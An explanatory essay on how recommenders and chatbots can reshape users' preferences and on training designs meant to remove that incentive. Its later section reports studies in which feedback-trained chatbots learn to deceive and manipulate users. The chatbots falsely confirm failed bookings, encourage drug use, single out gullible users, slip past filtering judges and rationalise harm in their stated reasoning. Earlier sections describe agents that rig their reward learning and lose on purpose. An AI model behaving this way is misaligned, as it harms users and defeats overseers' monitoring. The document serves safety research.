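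Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) combines information with endorsement and applies both to everyone at once. An AI system would act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, but only where those wishes agreed. The system would have to infer the result of a process that has never happened. Nobody has tested the proposal, and it isn't clear how anyone could, since there is no improved humanity to compare the answer with. The answer may also depend on the order in which people learn things. Ruth might end up with different convictions if she read two philosophers in the opposite order, and the designer would have to choose the order.

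Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda, without an experiment, for finding a target that doesn't depend on anyone's true preferences. They argue that preferences change and vary with context, so a general-purpose assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant, and other systems at standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A music service might then have to meet a standard such as "don't hide a genre from a listener who hasn't asked you to". Evaluators would measure success by finding out what standards people accept for a role and checking whether the system meets them. A considerable advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide which version of Ruth has the true preferences. But the people negotiating the standards have also spent years using these systems, and some roles, such as AI companion, are too new to have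 settled norms.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value before anyone collects any. Their main example comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), in which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried a method with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They adopt Charles Taylor's view that values are the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to be intimate. Only intimacy is a value, because it concerns what she cherishes about the friendship.

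A chatbot interviewed the participants about how ChatGPT should respond in three contentious situations, including one about a Christian girl considering an abortion. It turned what each person said into a "values card". People who began with an instruction such as "tell her what the Bible says" often ended with something broader, such as helping her find a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether moving from one card to another would make someone wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", whose best-supported values could guide the model's answers.

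In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't rank highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, though nobody had designated these people as experts. These results are encouraging about how people felt about the procedure, but they don't show that people would keep the same values after learning new information, or even a month later. Participants also said they had a clearer idea of what was important to them afterward. They may have discovered values they already held, but a chatbot that rephrases people's opinions might also have supplied some of the clarity. Having a human or a different model interview a random half of the participants would help distinguish these explanations.

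Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph and left that to future work. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and list as an open question how to distinguish genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

*Constructive Alignment* comes closest to using all the tests together. A system would try to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints on how it changes her:

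1. It must limit the conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
2. At the end of the period, she must not look back with too much dissatisfaction.
3. Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
4. Errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not grow.
5. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second constraint uses the preferences she ends with, so a successful conversion like Bob's would satisfy it. The third is there to catch such cases. At each time t, it measures

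divergence(t) = d(expected preferences under the system, expected preferences under the baseline)

where d is a measure of distance. The divergence must stay below a limit at every step, and the total over all steps must stay within a budget.

The formula compares average ratings, so it can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose Ruth would rate jazz at 50 without the service, and the service is equally likely to push her rating to 10 or to 90. Her expected rating is still 50, so the measured divergence is zero even though the service is certain to change her rating by 40 points. Comparing the full distribution of possible ratings would fix this. The first constraint also has a problem, because it does not distinguish between two ways of ending the conflict between Ruth's wish to learn the saxophone and her habit of scrolling. A system can help her practise, or it can talk her out of the saxophone.

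The paper leaves the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open, and it reports no experiment. It acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

### A reader after six months on a feed

An invented case shows how the tests can disagree. Joan starts using a personalised news feed in January. She rates, from 0 to 100, how much she wants to read about each of two political issues. A judge later compares her with similar readers who started with the same ratings but used a newest-first feed throughout.

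| When asked | Crime | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 80 |
| July, after six months on the feed | 80 | 35 |
| July, after seeing accurate local crime figures | 60 | 35 |
| September, after eight weeks on a newest-first feed | 45 | 60 |
| Similar readers, in both July and September | 35 | 75 |

The similar readers' interest in crime also rose by 15 points, perhaps because of a widely reported trial. The personalised feed therefore accounts for about 45 points of the July rise in Joan's interest in crime, and a 40-point drop in her interest in housing. These estimates come from a group average, and Joan might have differed from the group even without the personalised feed.

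The feed's log shows that Joan once lingered over a report of a burglary in her street. The feed then filled up with crime stories, and the housing stories nearly disappeared. When the judge shows her the log, Joan says she wouldn't have objected to the crime stories but would have objected to losing the housing ones. In July she had said that housing news was always dull, which sounds a lot like the fox in the fable deciding that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

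| Test | New interest in crime | Lost interest in housing |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Passes, since she wouldn't have resisted | Fails, since she would have |
| Information | Partly fails: 20 points depended on a false belief that burglaries had doubled | Passes: the figures made no difference |
| Endorsement | Passes: in July she is glad that she follows crime | Passes: in July she doesn't miss housing |
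| Stability | Mostly fails: by September, 10 of the 45 points remain | Mostly fails: 25 of the 40 points have come back |

For housing, the judge should give more weight to origin and stability. Joan's contentment in July is what we would expect if she had forgotten what she was missing, and crime figures were never likely to affect her view of housing. Bringing back some housing stories would also inconvenience her very little, because she can ignore them.

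Crime news is a harder case. Removing the stories because Joan's interest faded would overrule a wish she still has after learning the facts and seeing the log. Leaving them at their July level would reward the feed for a false belief it helped to create. On Ammann's account, the main fault is that Joan couldn't steer a process she didn't know about. The feed should therefore show her how much crime news it selects and let her set the amount.

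A record from before the exposure could change this verdict. If Joan had written in January that she wanted less crime news because it made her anxious, her endorsement in July would conflict with that earlier preference. To help determine whether she had overcome the anxiety or just got used to it, the judge could ask how she feels after reading the stories as well as whether she wants more of them.

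The September ratings are also ambiguous, because a newest-first feed may contain few good crime stories, and her interest may have faded because she had little to read. The judge could offer her equally good stories on both issues and see which she picks. The judge could also look at what she does elsewhere. If she has started going to meetings with the local police and asking informed questions, her interest may have become something like Daniel's love of jazz, even though it began like Finley's. Someone who doesn't work for the feed should also ask her again at the end of the eight weeks. If she wants the crime stories back when she knows the true figures and how the feed chose its stories, that gives the judge much better reason to treat the interest as her own than anything she said in July.

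## Removing the incentive to change preferences

It takes logs, comparison groups and interviews to decide whether Joan's interest in crime news is her own. A designer can try to prevent the problem by training the feed so that it never earns more by changing her. What has to go is what Carroll and colleagues call an influence incentive. An objective creates one if every policy that is best under it makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system:

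P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | best policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

As before, θ is the person's evaluative state at each step. Designers have tried to remove the system's incentives to change preferences by changing how far ahead it plans, how it learns its goal, which effects count towards its score and who judges the long-term results.

### How far ahead the system plans

Suppose a music service earns 5 points a session with Ruth's current tastes and would earn 5.5 with tastes it could give her. Changing her tastes takes ten sessions of music she doesn't yet like, which earn 1 point each. The service loses 10 × 4 = 40 points over those sessions and then gains an extra 0.5 points a session, so it breaks even after 80 more. It therefore benefits from changing her tastes only if it plans at least 91 sessions ahead.

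Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a person with two possible evaluative states, whom one particular action moves from the original state to the other for good. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future, with each step scored by the person's preferences at the time. Suppose that, for some ε above zero,

r̄(after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes the change) > ε

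If changing a person's preferences increases the reward at every later step, maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the planning horizon is long enough. The system loses reward only once, when it makes the change, so a smaller gain per step requires a longer horizon to outweigh that loss.

The proof assumes that the results of actions are certain, that the person can't change back and that the system gives distant rewards full weight. The last assumption matters in practice because if the service gives each session less than about 98.8% of the weight of the one before, converting Ruth never increases its total weighted reward, however far ahead it plans.

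A shorter horizon therefore removes some incentives. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes more steps than its horizon covers, and it may have no time to recover the cost of the forms it can learn. But a short horizon can also create an incentive, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of a feed that can show clickbait. Here is a version with invented scores, in which a single clickbait story permanently disillusions the reader:

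| Reader | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned | 2 | 1 |

A feed that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait, because clickbait earns 8 and news earns 5. A feed that plans five steps ahead would earn 8 + 4 × 2 = 16 by starting with clickbait, and 4 × 5 + 8 = 28 by showing news four times and then clickbait. The longer horizon accounts for what the feed loses when it loses the reader's trust, except at the last step, where the loss comes after the plan ends. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

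No planning horizon is safe in general. Carroll and colleagues show that a form of influence can increase a system's reward over a medium horizon but not over a shorter or longer one, so a designer has to know which kinds of influence are possible in a particular product before choosing a horizon. A feed that plans only one step ahead also gives up useful long-term planning.

### Incentives that the training setup brings out

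A system that is supposed to look only one step ahead may still learn to give up immediate reward for later reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there. They found that changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

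One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers its reward in the next round by one point. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failure because the agent gives up reward now to earn more later. A recommender would be doing the same if it accepted fewer clicks today to turn a user into someone who clicks more tomorrow.

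Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. The procedure tended to copy agents that had recently cooperated because they were in a better position when it compared scores, even though no individual agent was looking ahead.

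A test without any reward for actions had the same result. A program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other exactly zero in the next round. The program learned to guess zero under ordinary training, but under population-based training it often learned the guess that made future numbers easier to predict.

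Even without this kind of selection, a supposedly short-sighted algorithm can fail. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can therefore mistake the benefit of its previous move for a benefit of the current one. In these runs, the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect.

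Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a type of user an article raised their interest in its topic, and how much the top article interested users affected how likely they were to return. The recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, they had caused more change than equally accurate recommenders trained normally, though below 60% they had caused less.

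The researchers built the shifts in users into the simulation, so it can't show how large such shifts are on a real platform, but it does show that a training setup can amplify them without changing the objective. A company that runs several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most returning users is selecting in much the same way. Even if every version predicts only the next click, the selection would still reward changing users.

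Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any benefit from investing in the future goes to the next learner. This brought failures close to the ordinary level in the simple tests, though agents in small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't reduce the shifts in the news recommender. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies become different over time, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. Real users also differ, so the failure in the recommender is more relevant to a music service than the success in the simple tests.

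### Learning the goal while pursuing it

Horizons and selection affect how a system pursues a given reward. A system that is still learning what the reward should be may also gain more reward by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child can earn 10 points if the goal is banking but only 1 if it is medicine.

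Let h be the complete history of what the agent did and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history. The average reward function it learns is

e(h) = sum over R of P(R | h) × R

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change this average in expectation by how it behaves:

sum over h of P(h | policy) × e(h) is the same for every policy

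The condition must also hold from any point partway through. A process that fails it is riggable. A stricter property is being uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function is a fact about the environment and the agent's history is only evidence about that fact:

P(R | h) = sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The child's question can have any of these properties, depending on what the parents would say:

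| What the child knows | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Banking has a 50% chance either way, but if the parents disagree, the career depends on whom the child asks |
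| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent |

Now suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother costs one point whatever the goal turns out to be:

| Score according to | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| The banker reward | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 |
| The doctor reward | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

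Asking the father scores one point more than asking the mother under both candidate rewards. But a child who wants the highest score under whichever reward is finally learned will ask the mother, because asking her makes banking the goal and scores 9, while asking the father makes medicine the goal and scores 1. The child accepts a certain loss of one point under either reward to get the easier goal.

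Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions leads the best policy to make one. But an unriggable process can still be unsafe. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap and then lose on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

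### Asking what the answer would have been

A learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the system aims for the reward function it would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to follow instructions in an envelope. If it has to follow whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own instructions. If it has to follow what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, writing new instructions doesn't change what it has to do.

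They tested this in a small grid world, training each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning. The agent could collect money, worth 10 under the banker reward, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The father was nearby and the mother further away. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each career half the weight. The counterfactual agent's default was to go to the mother, so the answer she would give defined the correct goal, whether or not the agent asked her.

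| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
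| The same unknown answer from both | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes steps asking a question whose answer it could predict, because only the mother's actual answer lets it count the money in full. In the second, it avoids asking because either parent would give it a harder job. This looks like a success by the agent's own score, so a developer monitoring that score would not notice the problem.

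A music service that chooses when to survey Ruth could do the same. If she asks for unfamiliar composers in the morning and soothing playlists at midnight, and soothing playlists are easier to get right, the service earns more by surveying her at midnight. Fixing the time in advance or drawing it at random removes that choice. The service could still change what she will say at that time, and preventing this would require an estimate of what she would have said without the service.

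Removing this incentive makes the system less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. If Ruth can correct the service's goal at any time, the service can gain by influencing her corrections, but if she can't correct the goal, the designers have to get the learning process right in advance, including what counts as asking her.

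### Leaving out the path through the person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply a similar counterfactual to the person instead of the learning process. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say how a system should be rewarded for the state of that part and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Ruth's tastes are a good example, since few people would want to specify which tastes she should have.

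The service's choice of music affects its reward along two causal paths:

- choice of music → what Ruth hears → reward
- choice of music → Ruth's tastes → reward

A system that makes a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by supposing that the system could choose its effect on Ruth's tastes separately from all its other effects, and considering whether that choice would matter. In this diagram it would, because her tastes affect the reward.

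A path-specific objective removes the arrow from the choice of music to Ruth's tastes when it calculates the score. It evaluates an action a as

score(a) = reward if the service does a, but Ruth's tastes develop as they would under a default action

Her tastes still affect the score, so the service has to suit them, but it can't raise the score by changing them. In this invented example, the default is a varied mix:

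| What the service plays for a year | Score with the tastes it produces | Score with the tastes she would have had under the default |
|---|---|---|
| Varied mix | 70 | 70 |
| Short, loud tracks | 90 | 55 |
| Only her current favourites | 50 | 75 |

With an ordinary long-term objective, the service would choose the short, loud tracks, which score 90 because they reshape her tastes. Under the path-specific objective they score 55, so the service has no incentive to reshape her tastes that way. It instead chooses her current favourites, which she would enjoy if her tastes were what they would be under the varied mix. But a year of the same albums makes her tired of them, and the actual score is 50. The service has changed her tastes without any incentive to do so, and its objective can't measure the harm.

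Farquhar and colleagues recognise this limit. Their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when they face many competing influences. Proving that something is stable is an open problem. Carroll and colleagues say that a simulated recommender in the same paper shows this stability can fail, and suspect that it fails in many real settings.

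The score is also hard to calculate. No experiment can play Ruth a year of short, loud tracks while her tastes develop as though she had heard something else. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't determine these path-specific effects when they extend beyond a single step. The designer needs a causal model of how listening changes taste, and the rival models differ even on the direction of the change.

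### Scoring the future by today's preferences

A simpler way to keep a system from benefiting by changing Ruth's preferences is to score its whole plan by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues (2021) developed this approach, known as current-reward optimisation. Carroll and colleagues class it with objectives that score everything by the person's initial preferences. Like those objectives, it gives the service nothing to gain by making Ruth easier to please next month. It also has an advantage over a path-specific objective, because it needs no estimate of how her tastes would have developed without the service.

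In the clickbait example, a trusting reader scores clickbait at 8, so five clickbait stories have a planned score of 40, compared with 25 for ordinary news. But the reader loses trust after the first story and scores the other four at 1 each, so the actual total is 8 + 4 × 1 = 12. A path-specific objective with ordinary news as its default makes the same mistake, because it assumes that the reader remains trusting. In Carroll and colleagues' version of the example, the objectives that resemble these two methods both recommend clickbait at every step.

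Updating the reward function after each story would help the feed detect that the reader now prefers ordinary news, but only after the first clickbait story had done harm. Updating can also create an opposite incentive. Suppose the service predicts that hearing a friend's jazz records would change Ruth's taste, and that it would then have to play jazz, which scores badly under her current preferences. If it plans using those preferences and takes the later update into account, it has an incentive to keep her away from the records. To avoid this, it would have to plan as though no update would happen.

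### Letting an overseer judge the future

*MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", takes the long-term view away from the training process and gives it to an overseer. The system receives two rewards for each step:

step reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved future prospects. Training maximises the reward for each step separately, so the system gets no extra reward if a step later helps in a way the overseer didn't expect.

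In the clickbait example, an overseer might estimate that clickbait will lower the feed's score by 3 points in each of the next four steps. Clickbait then scores 8 − 12 = −4 and ordinary news scores 5, so the feed chooses news even though it plans only one step ahead. This works only if the overseer estimates a total future loss of more than 3 points. If they estimate only 2, clickbait scores 6 and the feed chooses it.

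Both MONA and current-reward optimisation stop a system from getting more reward later by making a person easier to please. Under current-reward optimisation, the system does the long-term planning, so it can still find a long and surprising plan that scores well by today's preferences, as with the five clickbait stories. MONA leaves long-term planning to the overseer. The system has no reason to learn an opaque multi-step strategy, because the overseer won't approve steps whose purpose they can't see. However, the system also misses good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise.

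*MONA* describes this as trading multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in unintended ways through a series of actions, for single-step reward hacking, which is easier to address. Single-step hacking can include influence, since a chatbot can win its overseer's approval by flattering them in one reply, without planning ahead. If the overseer is Ruth, and a year of the service's music has shaped what she approves of, her approval will carry that influence back into training. An overseer who hasn't used the service would avoid this but know less about what Ruth wants. Selecting among MONA-trained systems by their long-term results might also bring back the incentive, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

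### Accidental influence

A system can change a person's preferences even when it has no incentive to control them. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting at random. The best policy uses no information about the person, but its random actions may still change her preferences. In terms of causal diagrams, the system has no incentive to control those preferences because they don't affect its reward. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, the objective does create an influence incentive, because successful training produces a system that changes her preferences.

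A company that claims to have removed the incentive should therefore say which definition it means. A path-specific objective meets the narrower one, which guarantees only that the system doesn't use Ruth's tastes as a means to a higher score. Whether her tastes change anyway depends on Ruth as well as the objective, and the company can find out only by measuring them.

One response is to penalise any shift from a baseline, as in Carroll and colleagues' earlier work on recommenders. This does more than remove the incentive to change preferences, because it gives the system an incentive to keep them fixed. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive either way, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. If the baseline were how Ruth's preferences would have developed without the service, the penalty would allow changes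 she would have made anyway, but it would still discourage the service from playing her the record that got her interested in a new genre.

### Influence that people want

Suppose Ruth asks an AI tutor to teach her to appreciate jazz. Each of ten lessons scores −1 because it is hard work, and each of the next 40 listening sessions scores 3 if she has learned to follow the music and 0 if she hasn't. The course is worth −10 + 40 × 3 = 110 points to her. A path-specific objective that treats everything in Ruth's mind as delicate, with no lessons as the default, would score the later sessions as though she had learned nothing. The course would then be worth −10, so the tutor would score higher by not teaching her.

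The same would happen in therapy. Such an objective would also remove a music service's incentive to help Ruth discover that she loves Ethiopian jazz, if the designer counts her beliefs about music as part of her tastes.

With Farquhar and colleagues' method, a designer can treat only part of a person as delicate. The tutor's designer could reward improvements in Ruth's ability to follow a solo, but not gains from changing how much music she wants or how she feels about the company. The designer would have to separate skill clearly from taste, and Stigler and Becker's account of musical appreciation suggests this will be hard. Under MONA, a music teacher would instead approve exercises that are likely to help, so success would depend on the teacher's judgement about which changes are good for Ruth.

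Ruth can supply some of that judgement herself. Before the course begins, she could choose what she wants to be able to hear in the music, and the tutor's reward could depend on her progress towards that goal. If she later wants to change the goal, someone other than the tutor should ask her why, since the lessons may have improved her understanding of jazz or just made an easier goal more attractive.

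## Testing a trained language model for gaming its users' feedback

A chatbot company can choose its training objective carefully and still end up with a model that games feedback, meaning that it gets good ratings by influencing or misleading raters instead of serving them. The ratings will look good either way, so someone has to examine the model's conversations to find out whether it does this.

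### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, deliberately trained a chatbot on ratings that bad behaviour could improve. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model that already had safety training, and repeated this cycle:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, whose opening messages another model has written.
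2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a company would probably release that one. There were four kinds of conversation:

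| Conversation | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as return to heroin, and likes encouragement | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Asks for a reservation, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure about a harmful step, such as skipping medication, and will feel good after taking it | Leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
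| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot showed almost no problematic behaviour, apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the method finds new behaviour only by random sampling and the best-rated replies often went against the model's safety training.

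### Singling out 2% of users

Most people who ask a therapist about heroin don't want encouragement to use it, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded appropriate advice. The chatbot could see notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the others as independent.

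Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with nearly everyone else. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. The versions differed only in character traits. The chatbot encouraged the independent Mateo to explore the causes of his stress, but told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

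The chatbot could also learn to target gameable users from a cue unrelated to gullibility. Half of the users in the follow-up experiments were gameable. In one experiment, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with notes about gullibility, perhaps because a description of someone as gullible made it more cautious at first. In another experiment, nothing distinguished the users at the start, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

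Those two rates would probably change if gameable users were rarer. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is gameable is above 50%. If only 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot would need strong evidence that a particular user is one of them before trying it. Notes from earlier conversations can provide that evidence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the conference version of the study, that paid annotators are less exposed to this targeting because the model usually has no information about them.

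### Safety data and model judges

The researchers added examples of safe behaviour from two public datasets of human judgements to each training cycle. This did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. A likely reason is that the two kinds of data don't conflict. The chatbot can behave well on ordinary safety questions and still encourage the users whose ratings reward encouragement.

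They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point harm score. In another version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

In the booking and advice conversations, the judge missed subtle manipulation and left it in the training data. Filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But when the tool failed to book a film festival pass for one user, the chatbot trained on the filtered data suggested that reading so many subtitles would be tiring and that he should try a shorter film first. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but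 this didn't help much. Users will discover a false claim when they turn up without a ticket, but they may never learn that the tool failed if the chatbot persuades them to stay at home.

In the therapy and politics conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. If users consistently give slightly higher ratings to slightly more encouraging replies, training may make the chatbot's replies more encouraging than any in the training data.

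In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole. Each detector removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive in place, so another, harder-to-spot form can appear.

### What the standard tests missed

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The other measures how much its feedback on a poem or an argument depends on whether the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test asks the model to complete sentences. Higher scores are worse:

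| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original. The model with added safety data scored much better than the original, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A company that relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

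The tests cover quiz facts, poems and unfinished sentences, and contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. They might still have detected it if it had spread widely. It did spread to some extent; for example, the chatbot trained on advice conversations also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The politics model and the therapy model whose users were all gameable scored somewhat worse than the original on the quiz and toxicity tests, but no other model scored worse on any test.

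Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable alternative. When Williams and colleagues asked the therapy chatbot to write out its goals before replying, it occasionally described exploiting the user, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for him. In one test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, yet only one of 20 responses advised him against taking it. The prompt pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, which may have produced some of this reasoning. The advice was harmful either way, so an auditor should judge the advice rather than the reasoning.

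The study shows that feedback gaming can develop, but not how often it does in real products. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, made the booking tool fail every time, and made harmful choices feel good afterwards. They acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic. The models they trained had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. They argue that the result matters even if only a small minority of users reward harmful behavior, and that better training methods would make the manipulation more effective. The first argument is fairly convincing, because some people do reward bad advice. The second is a prediction, and companies with better methods may also have better safeguards. In particular, companies usually combine user ratings with other rewards, which might limit the problem.

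### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI combined user ratings with other rewards and still had to withdraw an update. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began to roll it back on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

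The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. User ratings were therefore one of several suspected causes. To measure their contribution, OpenAI would have to compare versions of the model trained with and without the added reward, and its account includes no such comparison.

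Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests found no serious problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

The trial could not have settled the matter, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had been trained to improve. If flattery earns a thumbs up in training, it will also earn one in the trial. A company needs at least one measure that was not used in training. In its first statement about the problem, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

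OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when the trial results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. These changes address the failure in April, when the flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise within days. They would be less likely to catch a model that misbehaves with only 2% of users, particularly if few of those users volunteer.

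### How a small bias becomes a large one

In February 2026, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explained mathematically how training on human comparisons can increase agreement with false beliefs. They start from the standard result that ideal training changes the probability of each response like this:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(β × reward)

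Here β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and each response either agrees with it or corrects it. The odds of agreement then become:

new odds = original odds × (average of exp(β × reward) for agreeing responses) / (average of exp(β × reward) for correcting responses)

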